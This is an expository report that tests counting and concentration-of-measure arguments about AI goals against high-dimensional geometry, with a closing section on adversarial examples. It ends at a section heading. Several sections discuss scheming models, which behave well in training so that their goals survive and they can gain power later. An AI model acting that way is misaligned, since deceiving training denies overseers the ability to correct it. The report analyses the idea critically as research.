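# Low intrinsic dimension of trained networks and the limits of concentration-of-measure reasoning about AI goals

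## The argument that most possible goals are misaligned, and its high-dimensional form

A large neural network contains billions of adjustable numbers, yet trained networks often vary along far fewer independent directions. Researchers loosely call this smaller number an intrinsic dimension. It bears on a long-running dispute in AI safety. Some writers argue that an advanced AI system will probably have goals that people would not want, because most possible goals are of that kind. They often describe possible goals as a vast space in which the acceptable ones fill a small corner, and argue that developers have little control over where in that space a trained system ends up. In a space of very many dimensions, a point picked at random almost always lies far from any target chosen in advance, which seems to strengthen the argument. But that result, in its familiar form, assumes that all directions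 are equally likely. Whether anything in a trained network satisfies this assumption is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which space is meant.

### Weights, activations and goals

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by along the way. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which lowers the network's error on a batch of examples or raises the reward it earns on a task. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves the weights at each step in the direction that reduces the error or increases the reward fastest. The weights normally stay fixed after training. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input, so they change from one input to the next.

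Weight space has one coordinate for each weight, and each point in it is a complete model. Activation space has one coordinate for each unit in some layer of the network, typically thousands, and each point in it is the state of that layer at one moment. The number of coordinates in a space is its ambient dimension, D. The space of goals, or of behaviours, has no agreed coordinates and so no agreed D. One can describe a behaviour as a complete table of which output follows which input, and a goal as a list of preferences with strengths or as a short program that ranks outcomes.

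People in this debate shift between these spaces, but a claim about "most" points in one space may not hold in another. For example, if a device has three on-off weights and answers "yes" only when all three are on, it has eight weight settings but only two behaviours, "always yes" and "always no". The probability of "always no" is one half if the two behaviours are treated as equally likely, but seven eighths if the eight settings are.

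This report uses a few terms from linear algebra throughout, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a layer has three units, and on four inputs its activations are (2, 2, 0), (−2, −2, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The ambient dimension is 3 because there are three units, but all four points lie in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. A flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane, is called a subspace. Its dimension is the number of independent directions needed to reach every point in it, which is 2 for this plane. The rank of a table of numbers is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains all its rows, so the table of these four points has rank 2.

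Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The first two coordinates each have a variance of 2.5, and the third has none. Covariance measures whether two coordinates move together, as the average product of their deviations from their means. For the first two coordinates it is 1.5, which is positive because they mostly rise and fall together. A covariance matrix collects all these figures, and the variance along any direction can be calculated from it, not just along the coordinate axes. The variance is 4 along the diagonal where the first two coordinates are equal and 1 along the diagonal where they are opposite. So the points occupy two dimensions, but 80 percent of their variance lies along one. An isotropic cloud with the same total variance would have a variance of about 1.67 in every direction.

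Two directions are orthogonal when they are at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them is then 0, compared with 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.

### Carlsmith's counting argument

The most careful statement of the "most goals" argument is in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the AI risk researcher Joe Carlsmith. It concerns schemers, models that behave well in training in order to pursue goals of their own later. Carlsmith considers only models that would score highly in training and asks what each kind would have to want. Suppose the developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the stretch of activity that training scores. A model that has learned exactly the intended goal must value gold coins in the episode. A model that has learned a slightly wrong goal must still value something that tracks the coins closely, and a model that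 cares about the reward itself must value the reward. A schemer can value almost anything, such as paperclips over all time, staples or happiness, provided the goal reaches beyond the episode. Any of these goals gives it a reason to collect the coins for now, so that training leaves its goal alone and it gains power later. In that sense more of the high-scoring models are schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce one.

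This is the strict counting argument, and Carlsmith does not rely on it. The inference holds only if SGD selects models as if every individual model were equally likely, but schemers differ from other models in ways that may affect which ones SGD selects. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. If Chinese restaurants outnumber Mexican ones ten to one, that is some evidence that he ate at a Chinese restaurant, but weaker evidence than it seems if he chose by cuisine and we don't know his taste.

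Even if most possible goals are misaligned, training may select strongly enough to avoid them, just as people build cars although most arrangements of car parts are not a car. Carlsmith supposes, purely for illustration, that there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps cancel the whole disadvantage, and a large training run may have a million or more. This works only if the steps distinguish schemers from other models. If both kinds of model earn identical rewards and nothing else in training separates them, more steps do not reduce the disadvantage.

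Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is a strong additional reason to think training would avoid them. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal, and describes the closing estimate as a gut number. It is about 25 percent, for a goal-directed model of somewhat better than human ability that understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. That is far from what a literal count at 2<sup>100</sup> to one would give. The estimate depends mostly on judgments about training, and the number of goals is mainly a reason to treat scheming as a serious possibility.

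### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. A network generalises when it performs well on examples it did not see in training, and overfits when it only memorises the ones it saw. A network must implement a fairly specific function to generalise, but it can do almost anything on unseen inputs if it overfits. There are therefore many more ways to overfit than to generalise, so SGD should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

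Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million possible input-output tables, a number with about 430 million digits. Among the tables that fit all 992 examples, the share that also gets more than half of the unseen sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet real networks generalise on this task.

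Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. The experiment added a term to the training objective that rewarded failure on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. They lay close in weight space to the networks that ordinary SGD finds, yet ordinary training misses such solutions. In the two-class example that Belrose and Pope reproduce, ordinary training reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new data, even though nearby solutions scored below 53 percent.

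Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. It works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice that way, but if applied to every orientation in which a die could come to rest, it predicts that dice often balance on their corners. They consider rescuing the argument by restricting the rule to whatever is most basic in the explanation of behaviour. That might justify counting goals if a network had a separate "goal slot" that drove everything else. They doubt that training produces such a slot, and think that talk of an AI's goals mostly summarises patterns in its behaviour. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at 0.1 percent or less.

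The parallel is decisive against treating all functions that fit the training data as equally likely, but it is weaker against other ways of counting. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, several commenters argued that simple functions correspond to many more weight settings than complicated ones do, much as "always no" does in the three-weight device. Counting weight settings would then predict generalisation correctly, and could still predict bad goals. A sceptic in the same thread asked what counting adds if simplicity supplies all the probabilities. Carlsmith replied that the success of SGD shows a bias towards some kind of function, but that Belrose and Pope had yet to say which kind and show that schemers fall outside it. A schemer pursues the same goal on new data as on old, so it does not obviously fail to generalise. Carlsmith's reply seems right, but it leaves the hazy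 argument without a numerical estimate.

Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that the space of goals appears to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure (a rule that assigns sizes or probabilities to sets of possibilities) rather than a count. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a forum essay, uses Bertrand's paradox to show how the answer can depend on the measure. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen uniformly on the circumference. It is 1/2 if a radius is chosen, then a point uniformly along it, and the chord is drawn through that point at right angles to the radius. It is 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is chosen uniformly over the disc. Each method is uniform over something different, so "random" has no definite meaning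 until somebody specifies the process that produces the chord, and for AI goals that process is training.

### How geometry enters

Writers in this literature often use spatial language, but for different purposes. In the critical essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges collects passages by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards superintelligence as likely to be fatal. One passage describes an enormous space of possible minds in which "all human beings occupy a relatively tiny volume". Another calls the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained. Gyges reads both as the same counting argument and compares it to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. The comparison fits the second passage better, because the small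 volume of human minds gives a reason to doubt that an AI must resemble us but does not by itself imply any probability.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth spent part of a talk building intuitions about high-dimensional problem spaces. He sees the central difficulty as one of information, because people must supply enough bits about human values to narrow a huge search space to the solutions compatible with those values. Each bit halves the space, as in Carlsmith's example of the hundred steps. This claim is about the size of a search and does not involve angles or distances.

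A forum post that coined the term "proxi-antipodes" for points that lie almost as far as possible from a given point does use distances. Its author imagines ten human preferences, each scored from −100 to 100, with ideal values at the extremes. Reversing one preference moves the point 200 units and reversing all ten moves it about 632, so one mistake in ten covers almost a third of the maximum distance. The author also suggests that in many dimensions numerous points can all be near-opposites of one another, so that avoiding one bad outcome does little to avoid the rest. This is not strictly possible, because three directions cannot all be more than 120 degrees apart from each other in any number of dimensions. The practical warning still holds, because high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many directions at right angles, and two outcomes that differ in half of their preferences,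 which puts them at right angles, are already 71 percent of the maximum distance apart.

The post also gives the probability that developers get every preference right. If they have an independent 98 percent chance of getting each one right, they get ten preferences all right about 82 percent of the time, and a hundred all right about 13 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that developers aim well at each preference, rather than drawing a goal at random. The probability falls because the chances are independent. If all hundred preferences depended on a single underlying factor, it would stay at 98 percent.

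Mikhail Samin (2025), in *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, argues that a sufficiently capable system that knows it is in training will pursue maximum reward whatever its ultimate goal, to keep training from changing it. Its reward then depends on its ability and not its goal, so the gradient that SGD follows carries no information about the goal. Samin concludes that the region of weight space with the most capable agents contains them "with goals as a free parameter". If so, training cannot take the hundred easy steps in Carlsmith's example, because no step would favour one goal over another. Carlsmith is less sure that reward is independent of the goal, because scheming takes extra reasoning that may reduce a model's reward. By "random", Samin means that developers cannot choose the system's goal, not that all goals are equally likely, and allows that training may favour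 goals with shorter descriptions.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a simple objection to this whole family of arguments in a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most directions in which one can fire a gun miss the target, but we can infer little from this about how often a person who aims will hit it. Joe Rogero replied in October 2025 that if the target is beyond the Moon and the weapon is a musket, one can predict a miss with confidence. MacAskill's point concerns the shooter's aim and Rogero's concerns the gun's range, and neither can be inferred from the fraction of directions that miss.

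None of these writers bases the argument on a theorem about concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces every smoothly varying quantity is almost constant over almost all points. Talk of vast spaces and tiny targets may well lead readers to add such a theorem themselves, but the fully geometric argument is partly a reconstruction. It has three versions, which need different assumptions.

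In version (a), a random goal direction is nearly orthogonal to human values. If human values are one direction in a space of D dimensions and the AI's goal is another, drawn uniformly at random, the cosine between them will typically be around 1/√D in size, or 0.01 when D is 10,000. Such a goal is indifferent to human values, and any danger comes from what the system does to people while pursuing something else. The post on proxi-antipodes comes closest to this version, though its author does not draw directions at random.

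In version (b), acceptable goals fill a negligible share of the volume of the space of goals. Each goal is a point, and the acceptable goals form a region around or among the ones people want. If a goal has k independent features and each must fall within the right nine tenths of its range, the acceptable share is 0.9<sup>k</sup>, which is about 0.00003 for a hundred features. The passages that Gyges quotes suggest this version. This version requires a measure on the space of goals, which is hard to choose because of Bertrand's paradox, and a reason to think that training samples from that measure.

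Version (c) is the claim that bad goals take up nearly all of the solution set, meaning all the weight settings that reach a given training loss or score. Samin's argument is of this kind, and so is the strict counting argument if it counts weight settings instead of goals. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* defended a cruder argument that, among all possible weight settings of an immense network, some fraction would be superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The essay's author replied that, by the same reasoning, hardly any animal cleverer than a mouse should have legs, since most DNA sequences that could build a brain that capable would build no legs. Version (c) partly avoids this objection because it counts only weight settings that training has already selected for their score. Another advantage is that weight space has definite coordinates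 and a definite starting distribution, from which developers draw the initial weights, so researchers can at least measure how training moves through it.

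## How concentration of measure works and what unequal directions change

Versions (a) and (b) of the geometric argument depend on a few theorems about high-dimensional space. These theorems are usually stated for isotropic distributions, which have the same spread in every direction, and each proof uses that equality. Most of the theorems still hold when the spread is unequal, but with a smaller number in place of D. That number depends on the distribution and the theorem.

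### Two random directions

Two directions, each drawn uniformly at random in D dimensions, can be represented by arrows of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Because every direction is equally likely, rotating the space changes none of the probabilities, so we can rotate it until the second arrow points along the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the first arrow. The squares of that arrow's D coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/D. The cosine averages zero because an arrow and its reverse are equally likely, so its variance is 1/D and its standard deviation is exactly 1/√D. Vershynin (2025) derives the same figure in a similar way in *High-Dimensional Probability*. Both rotating the space and treating the coordinates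 as interchangeable rely on every direction being equally likely.

Large cosines are much rarer than the small standard deviation alone guarantees. The cosine exceeds t with probability at most exp(−Dt²/2), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Keith Ball's *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (1997) gives a short geometric proof. The arrows whose cosine with a fixed direction exceeds t all end in a cap on the surface of a ball of radius 1. Joining the cap to the ball's centre makes a solid cone, and the cone's share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of its surface. For t up to about 0.7, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1−t²). Shrinking a ball's radius by some factor shrinks its volume by that factor to the power D, so the cone's share is at most (1−t²)<sup>D/2</sup>, which is never more than exp(−Dt²/2). The proof requires all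 directions to be equally likely, because it treats the cap's share of the surface as the probability that an arrow ends there.

The probability that the cosine is near z is proportional to (1−z²)<sup>(D−3)/2</sup>. In three dimensions the exponent is zero and every cosine is equally likely, while in thousands of dimensions almost all cosines are close to zero. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this distribution as a baseline for comparing embeddings, the vectors by which a network represents pieces of text. It treats a cosine as significant if it is more than three standard deviations from zero, or about 0.047 when D is 4,096.

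### Thin shells and smooth functions

A standard Gaussian vector has D independent coordinates, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is a sum of D squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean D and standard deviation √(2D). For D = 4,096, the squared length is 4,096 give or take about 91, so the length is 64 give or take 0.7. Almost all such vectors therefore lie in a thin shell. As D grows, the radius of the shell grows like √D but its thickness stays about the same.

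This happens even though the bell curve is highest at the centre. A case study from Stan, a statistical software project, explains why with a simpler example. If each of 100 trials succeeds with probability 0.8, the most likely sequence is 100 successes. Yet 99 percent of the time the number of successes lies between 69 and 90, because far more sequences have about 80 successes than 100. Similarly, the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has the highest density but almost no volume around it. A solid ball also has most of its volume far from the centre. Vershynin's textbook points out that more than 99 percent of the volume of a D-dimensional ball of radius 1 lies within 5/D of its surface.

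Equal spread matters because it makes the D terms in the squared length similar in size, so their fluctuations mostly cancel. If one term were ten thousand times larger than all the others together, the length would vary about as much as that one coordinate does.

Both facts are instances of Lévy's lemma, which applies to every Lipschitz function on the sphere. A function is Lipschitz if its value never changes faster than some fixed rate as its input moves. With a rate of 1, the values at two points 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.1. The cosine with a fixed direction and the distance to a fixed point are both Lipschitz on the unit sphere. In the form of the lemma given in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets* (Klartag, 2025), a function with rate L differs from its average by t or more on at most a share C·exp(−cD(t/L)²) of the sphere, where the constants C and c depend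 on neither the function nor D. Opposite points on the sphere are 2 apart, so a function with rate 1 could in principle vary by 2, but in 4,096 dimensions it stays within a few hundredths of its average almost everywhere.

The proof starts from the half of the sphere where the function is at or below its median. If the rate is 1, every point within a distance t of that half has a value no more than t above the median. Lévy showed that, of all sets that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the least area within a distance t of it. The points further than t from a hemisphere form a cap, and Ball's estimate shows that this cap is tiny. So the function can exceed its median by more than t only on a tiny share of the sphere. The argument measures sets by their surface area, which is valid only if all parts of the sphere are equally likely. If the probability is instead concentrated in two separate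 clumps, a smooth function can take one value on one clump and a quite different value on the other.

Concentration also occurs outside the sphere. Pestov (2010), in *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory*, describes a version for lists of d yes-or-no answers, each determined by an independent fair coin toss, where the distance between two lists is the fraction of answers on which they differ. A function with rate 1 exceeds its median by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2ε²d), which is about two in a billion when d is 1,000 and ε is 0.1. Independence here, like equal spread on the sphere, means that many separate contributions of similar size mostly cancel. If a single underlying factor determined all thousand answers, only two lists would ever occur, and the fraction of "yes" answers would be either 0 or 1.

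### When some directions carry more variance

The natural axes of an unequal distribution are the principal axes of its covariance matrix Σ. They are at right angles to each other, and the coordinates along them are uncorrelated. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues of Σ. The largest eigenvalue is λ<sub>max</sub>, their sum is the total variance, tr Σ, and the sum of their squares is tr(Σ²). In the earlier example of four points in a layer of three units, the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 0, so tr Σ is 5 and tr(Σ²) is 17.

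Now draw two independent vectors from a distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. Their inner product is a sum with one term for each axis. In the average of its square, the products of different terms vanish because the coordinates are uncorrelated, and each axis contributes the square of its eigenvalue. The mean squared inner product is therefore tr(Σ²), and the mean squared length of a vector is tr Σ. Dividing the root-mean-square inner product by the mean squared length gives

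√tr(Σ²) / tr Σ = 1/√PR, where PR = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²).

PR, the participation ratio, equals k when k axes share the variance equally and the rest have none. It is 25/17, or about 1.5, for the four points, and D for an isotropic distribution, so the formula gives the figure of 1/√D in that case. The formula is exact for every distribution with this covariance. Its value differs slightly from the typical cosine because a cosine divides by the actual lengths of the two vectors, while the formula divides by their mean squared length. The two agree closely when lengths vary little.

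For a Gaussian, the participation ratio also determines how thin the shell is. The squared length has mean tr Σ and variance 2·tr(Σ²), so its standard deviation is √(2/PR) times its mean.

Lévy's lemma needs a different replacement for D. Cohen-Steiner and De Vitis (2020) note in *Spectral Properties of Radial Kernels and Clustering in High Dimensions* that the Gaussian version of the lemma still holds for unequal variances if the largest eigenvalue replaces the common variance. Stretching a standard Gaussian along the principal axes produces the unequal cloud. The stretch lengthens distances by a factor of at most √λ<sub>max</sub>, so a function with rate 1 on the stretched cloud has a rate of at most √λ<sub>max</sub> on the original one, where the isotropic lemma applies. The function therefore fluctuates by about √λ<sub>max</sub> or less. Position along the longest axis reaches this limit,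 with a standard deviation of exactly √λ<sub>max</sub>. The cloud as a whole has a typical size of √tr Σ, which is √r times as large, where r = tr Σ/λ<sub>max</sub> is the effective rank. The probability that the function exceeds its mean by a fraction s of the cloud's size is therefore at most exp(−rs²/2), the same form as before with r in place of D.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) proved that the participation ratio always lies between the effective rank r and r². Both measures of effective dimension equal the number of axes with non-zero variance when those axes share it equally, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose one axis of a 4,096-dimensional cloud holds 10 percent of the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The effective rank is 10 and the participation ratio is about 98. Two random vectors from this cloud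 are still nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of 0.1, yet the position along the long axis varies by nearly a third of the cloud's size. The participation ratio is therefore the right measure for an argument about random pairs, and the effective rank is the right one for an argument about every smooth feature.

The names vary across fields. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) notes that "effective rank" in statistics usually means r, and relates the participation-ratio form to what geometers call "stable rank". Rudelson and Vershynin (2018), in *Small Ball Probabilities for Linear Images of High Dimensional Distributions*, define the stable rank of a matrix A as the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, rounded down to a whole number. If A turns an isotropic cloud into one with covariance Σ, the stable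 rank of A is r rounded down.

Their main theorem bears on version (b), the chance of landing in a small region. It takes a vector X with independent coordinates, each of which lands within t of any given number with probability at most p. The matrix A then stretches X. If the coordinates have mean zero and variance 1, AX has a typical length of √tr Σ. The probability that AX lands in any given ball of radius t times that length is at most (Cp)<sup>0.9r</sup>, where r is the stable rank and C is a constant. When the coordinates have a smooth density, p is roughly proportional to t for small t, so halving the radius cuts the bound by a factor of 2<sup>0.9r</sup>. This factor is a little under 1,000 for a stable rank of 11, and has more than 1,100 digits for a stable rank of 4,096.

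### An example in 4,096 dimensions

Two Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions both have mean zero and a total variance of 1. In the first, all directions have equal variance. In the second, ten directions each hold 9 percent of the variance, and the remaining 4,086 share the last 10 percent equally.

| | Equal spread | Ten directions hold 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 4,096 | 12.3 |
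| Effective rank | 4,096 | 11.1 |
| Typical cosine of two random vectors | 0.016 | 0.28 |
| Chance of a cosine above 0.5 | below exp(−512), about 10<sup>−222</sup> | about 4 percent |
| Typical variation in length | 1 percent | 20 percent |

The 4 percent comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.28. A calculation using the exact shape of the distribution gives about 3.5 percent. Either way, an event that would practically never happen in the first cloud happens about once in every 25 to 30 pairs in the second. The significance threshold of 0.047 mentioned above also assumes isotropy. In the second cloud, a typical pair of unrelated vectors has a cosine six times that threshold.

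The cosine of 0.28 assumes that both vectors come from the cloud. The typical cosine with a fixed target depends on the target's direction. Vershynin's book shows that the mean squared inner product of a random vector with a fixed direction is the variance along that direction. If the target lies in the subspace spanned by the ten main directions, the typical cosine is about 0.30. If it lies in the span of the other 4,086, the typical cosine is about 0.005. If it is a random direction in the full space, the typical cosine is 1/64, as in the isotropic cloud. So unequal spread brings random vectors closer to a target only if the target lies mostly along the main directions. For version (a), a low-dimensional distribution of AI goals would therefore not by itself make those goals resemble human values.

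A low effective dimension makes a target easier to hit only if the target is wide enough to tolerate the small variance left in the minor directions. The points' components in these 4,086 directions lie close to a thin shell, so nearly every point in the cloud is about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) away from the ten-dimensional subspace that holds most of the variance. A ball of radius 0.25 therefore contains a random point with probability below exp(−190), wherever its centre is, even though the participation ratio is only 12. A ball of radius 0.5 around the centre of the cloud contains about one point in 600, compared with fewer than one in exp(1,300) for the isotropic cloud. The theorem of Rudelson and Vershynin permits both results because it gives only an upper limit on the probability.

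Bartlett and colleagues studied linear regression with more parameters than training examples, where the model can fit noisy data perfectly. The noise does little harm to predictions on new data only if it can spread over many more low-variance directions than there are training examples. To check this condition, they remove the largest eigenvalues and compute both measures of effective dimension from the rest. In the second cloud above, removing the ten largest eigenvalues raises both measures from about a dozen to 4,086.

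A non-zero mean destroys near-orthogonality even if the vectors vary equally in every direction around it. If every vector is a common mean μ plus independent variation, the average inner product of two vectors is the squared length of μ. When μ is as long as the typical variation around it, the typical cosine is one half in any number of dimensions, and about half of all pairs have a cosine above 0.5. Subtracting the mean restores near-orthogonality, but the cosine then measures whether two vectors differ from the mean in the same way, rather than whether they are similar overall.

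### How low is low enough

The second cloud has a participation ratio of 12, but a trained network may have a measured dimension in the hundreds or more. By the cap estimate, if k directions share all the variance equally, the chance of a cosine above 0.5 is at most exp(−k/8), which is far smaller when k is in the hundreds than when it is 12.

| Equal directions (k) | Typical cosine | Upper bound on the chance of a cosine above 0.5 |
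|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 29 percent |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.2 percent |
| 100 | 0.10 | 4 in a million |
| 200 | 0.07 | exp(−25), about 1 in 70 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | exp(−125), about 10<sup>−54</sup> |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | exp(−512), about 10<sup>−222</sup> |

The bound is loose in low dimensions, and the true probability for ten directions is about 6 percent. Going from 4,096 directions to 200 multiplies the bound by more than 10<sup>200</sup>, but the event is practically impossible in both cases. Its probability reaches 1 percent only when the number of directions falls to about 20. A dimension in the hundreds therefore keeps most of the concentration, even when D is a billion, because the bound does not depend on D.

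The answer also depends on how large a cosine counts as close. The bound allows a probability of p for a cosine above t only if there are at most 2·ln(1/p)/t² directions, where ln is the natural logarithm. If p is 1 percent, the limit is about 11 directions for a cosine of 0.9, 37 for 0.5, and 920 for 0.1. With 200 directions, a cosine above 0.5 essentially never happens, while one above 0.1 happens about 8 percent of the time. Anyone who claims that a dimension is low enough to defeat a concentration argument therefore has to say how much similarity the argument is about.

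Having several acceptable targets makes almost no difference in 4,096 dimensions but could make a large difference in ten. Ball uses the cap estimate to work out how many caps it takes to cover a sphere. In 4,096 dimensions, it takes at least exp(512) targets for every possible direction to have a cosine of 0.5 or more with at least one of them. In ten dimensions, the same calculation with the exact size of the cap gives a minimum of 18.

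Some concentration remains even in a dozen dimensions. Pestov drew 100,000 points from a 14-dimensional Gaussian and found that their distances from a randomly chosen point clustered clearly around the average. Likewise, most pairs of vectors in the example's second cloud are closer to a right angle than to the same direction. But these patterns no longer hold with near-certainty, so the exceptions cannot be ignored.

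### Defining dimension by concentration

All the measures so far come from a covariance matrix, which does not capture the whole shape of a distribution. Pestov, in *Intrinsic dimension of a dataset*, takes the opposite approach and defines dimension by the amount of concentration itself. A dataset in this theory is a set of points with distances and probabilities, and its features are all the Lipschitz functions on it with rate 1. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest probability, over all features, that a feature exceeds its median by at least ε. It falls quickly if every feature is nearly constant, and slowly if even one feature varies a lot. The concentration dimension is

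1 / [2 × (the area under α from ε = 0 to ε = 1)]².

Pestov designed this intrinsic dimension to satisfy three axioms. First, the dimension must grow without limit for a family of datasets exactly when every feature becomes nearly constant. Second, two datasets whose features behave almost identically must have almost the same dimension. Third, the n-dimensional sphere must have a dimension roughly proportional to n, so that the scale agrees with ordinary usage.

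These requirements can make the concentration dimension surprisingly low. For example, suppose two unit spheres of very high dimension lie parallel to each other at a distance of 1, and a random point is equally likely to fall on either. The feature that marks which sphere a point is on is 0 for half of the points and 1 for the other half. So α equals one half up to ε = 1, the area under it is one half, and the concentration dimension is 1, however large D is. Every feature is nearly constant within each sphere, so the whole dataset looks like two points to an observer who measures features.

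A single point has infinite dimension because none of its features varies, so the area under α is zero. This counterintuitive result follows from the axioms. Every feature is nearly constant on a sphere of very high dimension, so by the second axiom the sphere must have almost the same dimension as a point, and by the third that dimension must be very large. A low concentration dimension means that at least one feature separates a dataset's points well, not that the dataset is small or simple.

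Other measures of dimension give very different answers for the two spheres. As D grows, their effective rank approaches 5 and their participation ratio approaches 25. A formula by Chávez and colleagues divides the squared mean distance between random points by twice the variance of that distance, and gives about 49. Pestov also discusses this formula, but his figure of about 98 leaves out the factor of two. Methods that count the directions in which a point can move locally give a number close to D. All of these are valid measures of different things, but only the concentration dimension reflects that one feature splits the dataset in half.

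Even that fact is useful only if the two clumps of possible goals differ in whether they are acceptable to people. We could not then use concentration to predict which clump a trained system would land in. If the clumps differed only in some irrelevant respect, each would still be a high-dimensional sphere, and a trained system would be as unlikely as before to land in a small target inside one of them.

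Pestov points out two further problems with the concentration dimension. It is generally infeasible to compute, because it involves every possible Lipschitz function, and the feature that separates the points may be too complicated to use. For example, a set of N points that are all at distance 1 from one another has concentration dimension 1, because any arbitrary way of dividing the points in half counts as a feature. Hanika, Schneider and Stumme (2018), in *Intrinsic Dimension of Geometric Data Sets*, made the idea computable by following Pestov's suggestion to restrict it to a chosen set of features that are easy to compute. The dimension of a dataset then depends on which features are chosen.

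## A concentration argument tested on real data: the case of adversarial examples

A concentration theorem constrains real data only if the data are spread widely enough, which researchers can measure. The best-documented test of this kind in machine learning concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a classifier (a network that assigns each input to a class, such as "cat" or "truck"). In 2018, several research groups used concentration of measure to argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable for broad kinds of high-dimensional data. Measurements over the next three years showed that common image datasets do not meet the argument's main premise.

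An image with n pixel values is a point in n dimensions. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have 784 values each, and the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 3,072. The size of a change to an image is either the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image or the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a common limit on the largest change is 8/255, a difference people barely notice. A classifier's adversarial error is the share of inputs that it gets wrong, either unaltered or after some change within the limit. A robust classifier has a low adversarial error.

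### Why evenly spread inputs would make errors unavoidable

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a network must tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the points are spread evenly over each sphere. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

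The explanation starts from the error region, the set of points on the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose it covers 1 percent of the sphere. Of all regions that size, a cap has the greatest average distance from the other points, by the same geometric fact that underlies Lévy's lemma. In n dimensions, a random point's coordinates are typically about 1/√n in size, so this cap begins only 2.33/√n from the equator, or about 0.10 when n is 500. A typical point is therefore at most about 0.10 from an error, however the errors are arranged. In 50,000 dimensions the distance would be 0.01.

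Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and the measured distances were close to the largest the theorem allows. A network on this task could therefore become much more robust only by making fewer errors. One simple design, trained on unlimited fresh data, learned to make no errors and had no adversarial examples.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to classifiers that make no errors on unchanged inputs. If the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the sphere, the rest covers at least half. By Lévy's argument, the points further than ε from the rest, measured along the surface, then make up at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere. Only these points are safe, because any other point either already has the wrong label or can get one by moving ε or less.

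This gives the safe share of the sphere, but the argument needs the safe share of the class's inputs, which may not be spread evenly over the sphere. Let V be the highest density of the class divided by the density it would have if it were spread evenly. An input from the class is then safe with probability at most V times the safe share of the sphere.

The argument depends on V. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the safe share of the sphere is about one in 7.4 million. If the class is spread evenly over the whole sphere, V is 1 and practically no input is safe. If it is spread evenly over only the part where 23 particular coordinates are positive, V is 2<sup>23</sup>, or about 8.4 million, and the bound guarantees nothing. Restricting fewer than 1 percent of the coordinates is therefore enough to remove the guarantee at this ε, although it does not show that a robust classifier exists.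 Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and it depends on the density in the same way.

### Measuring the concentration of image data

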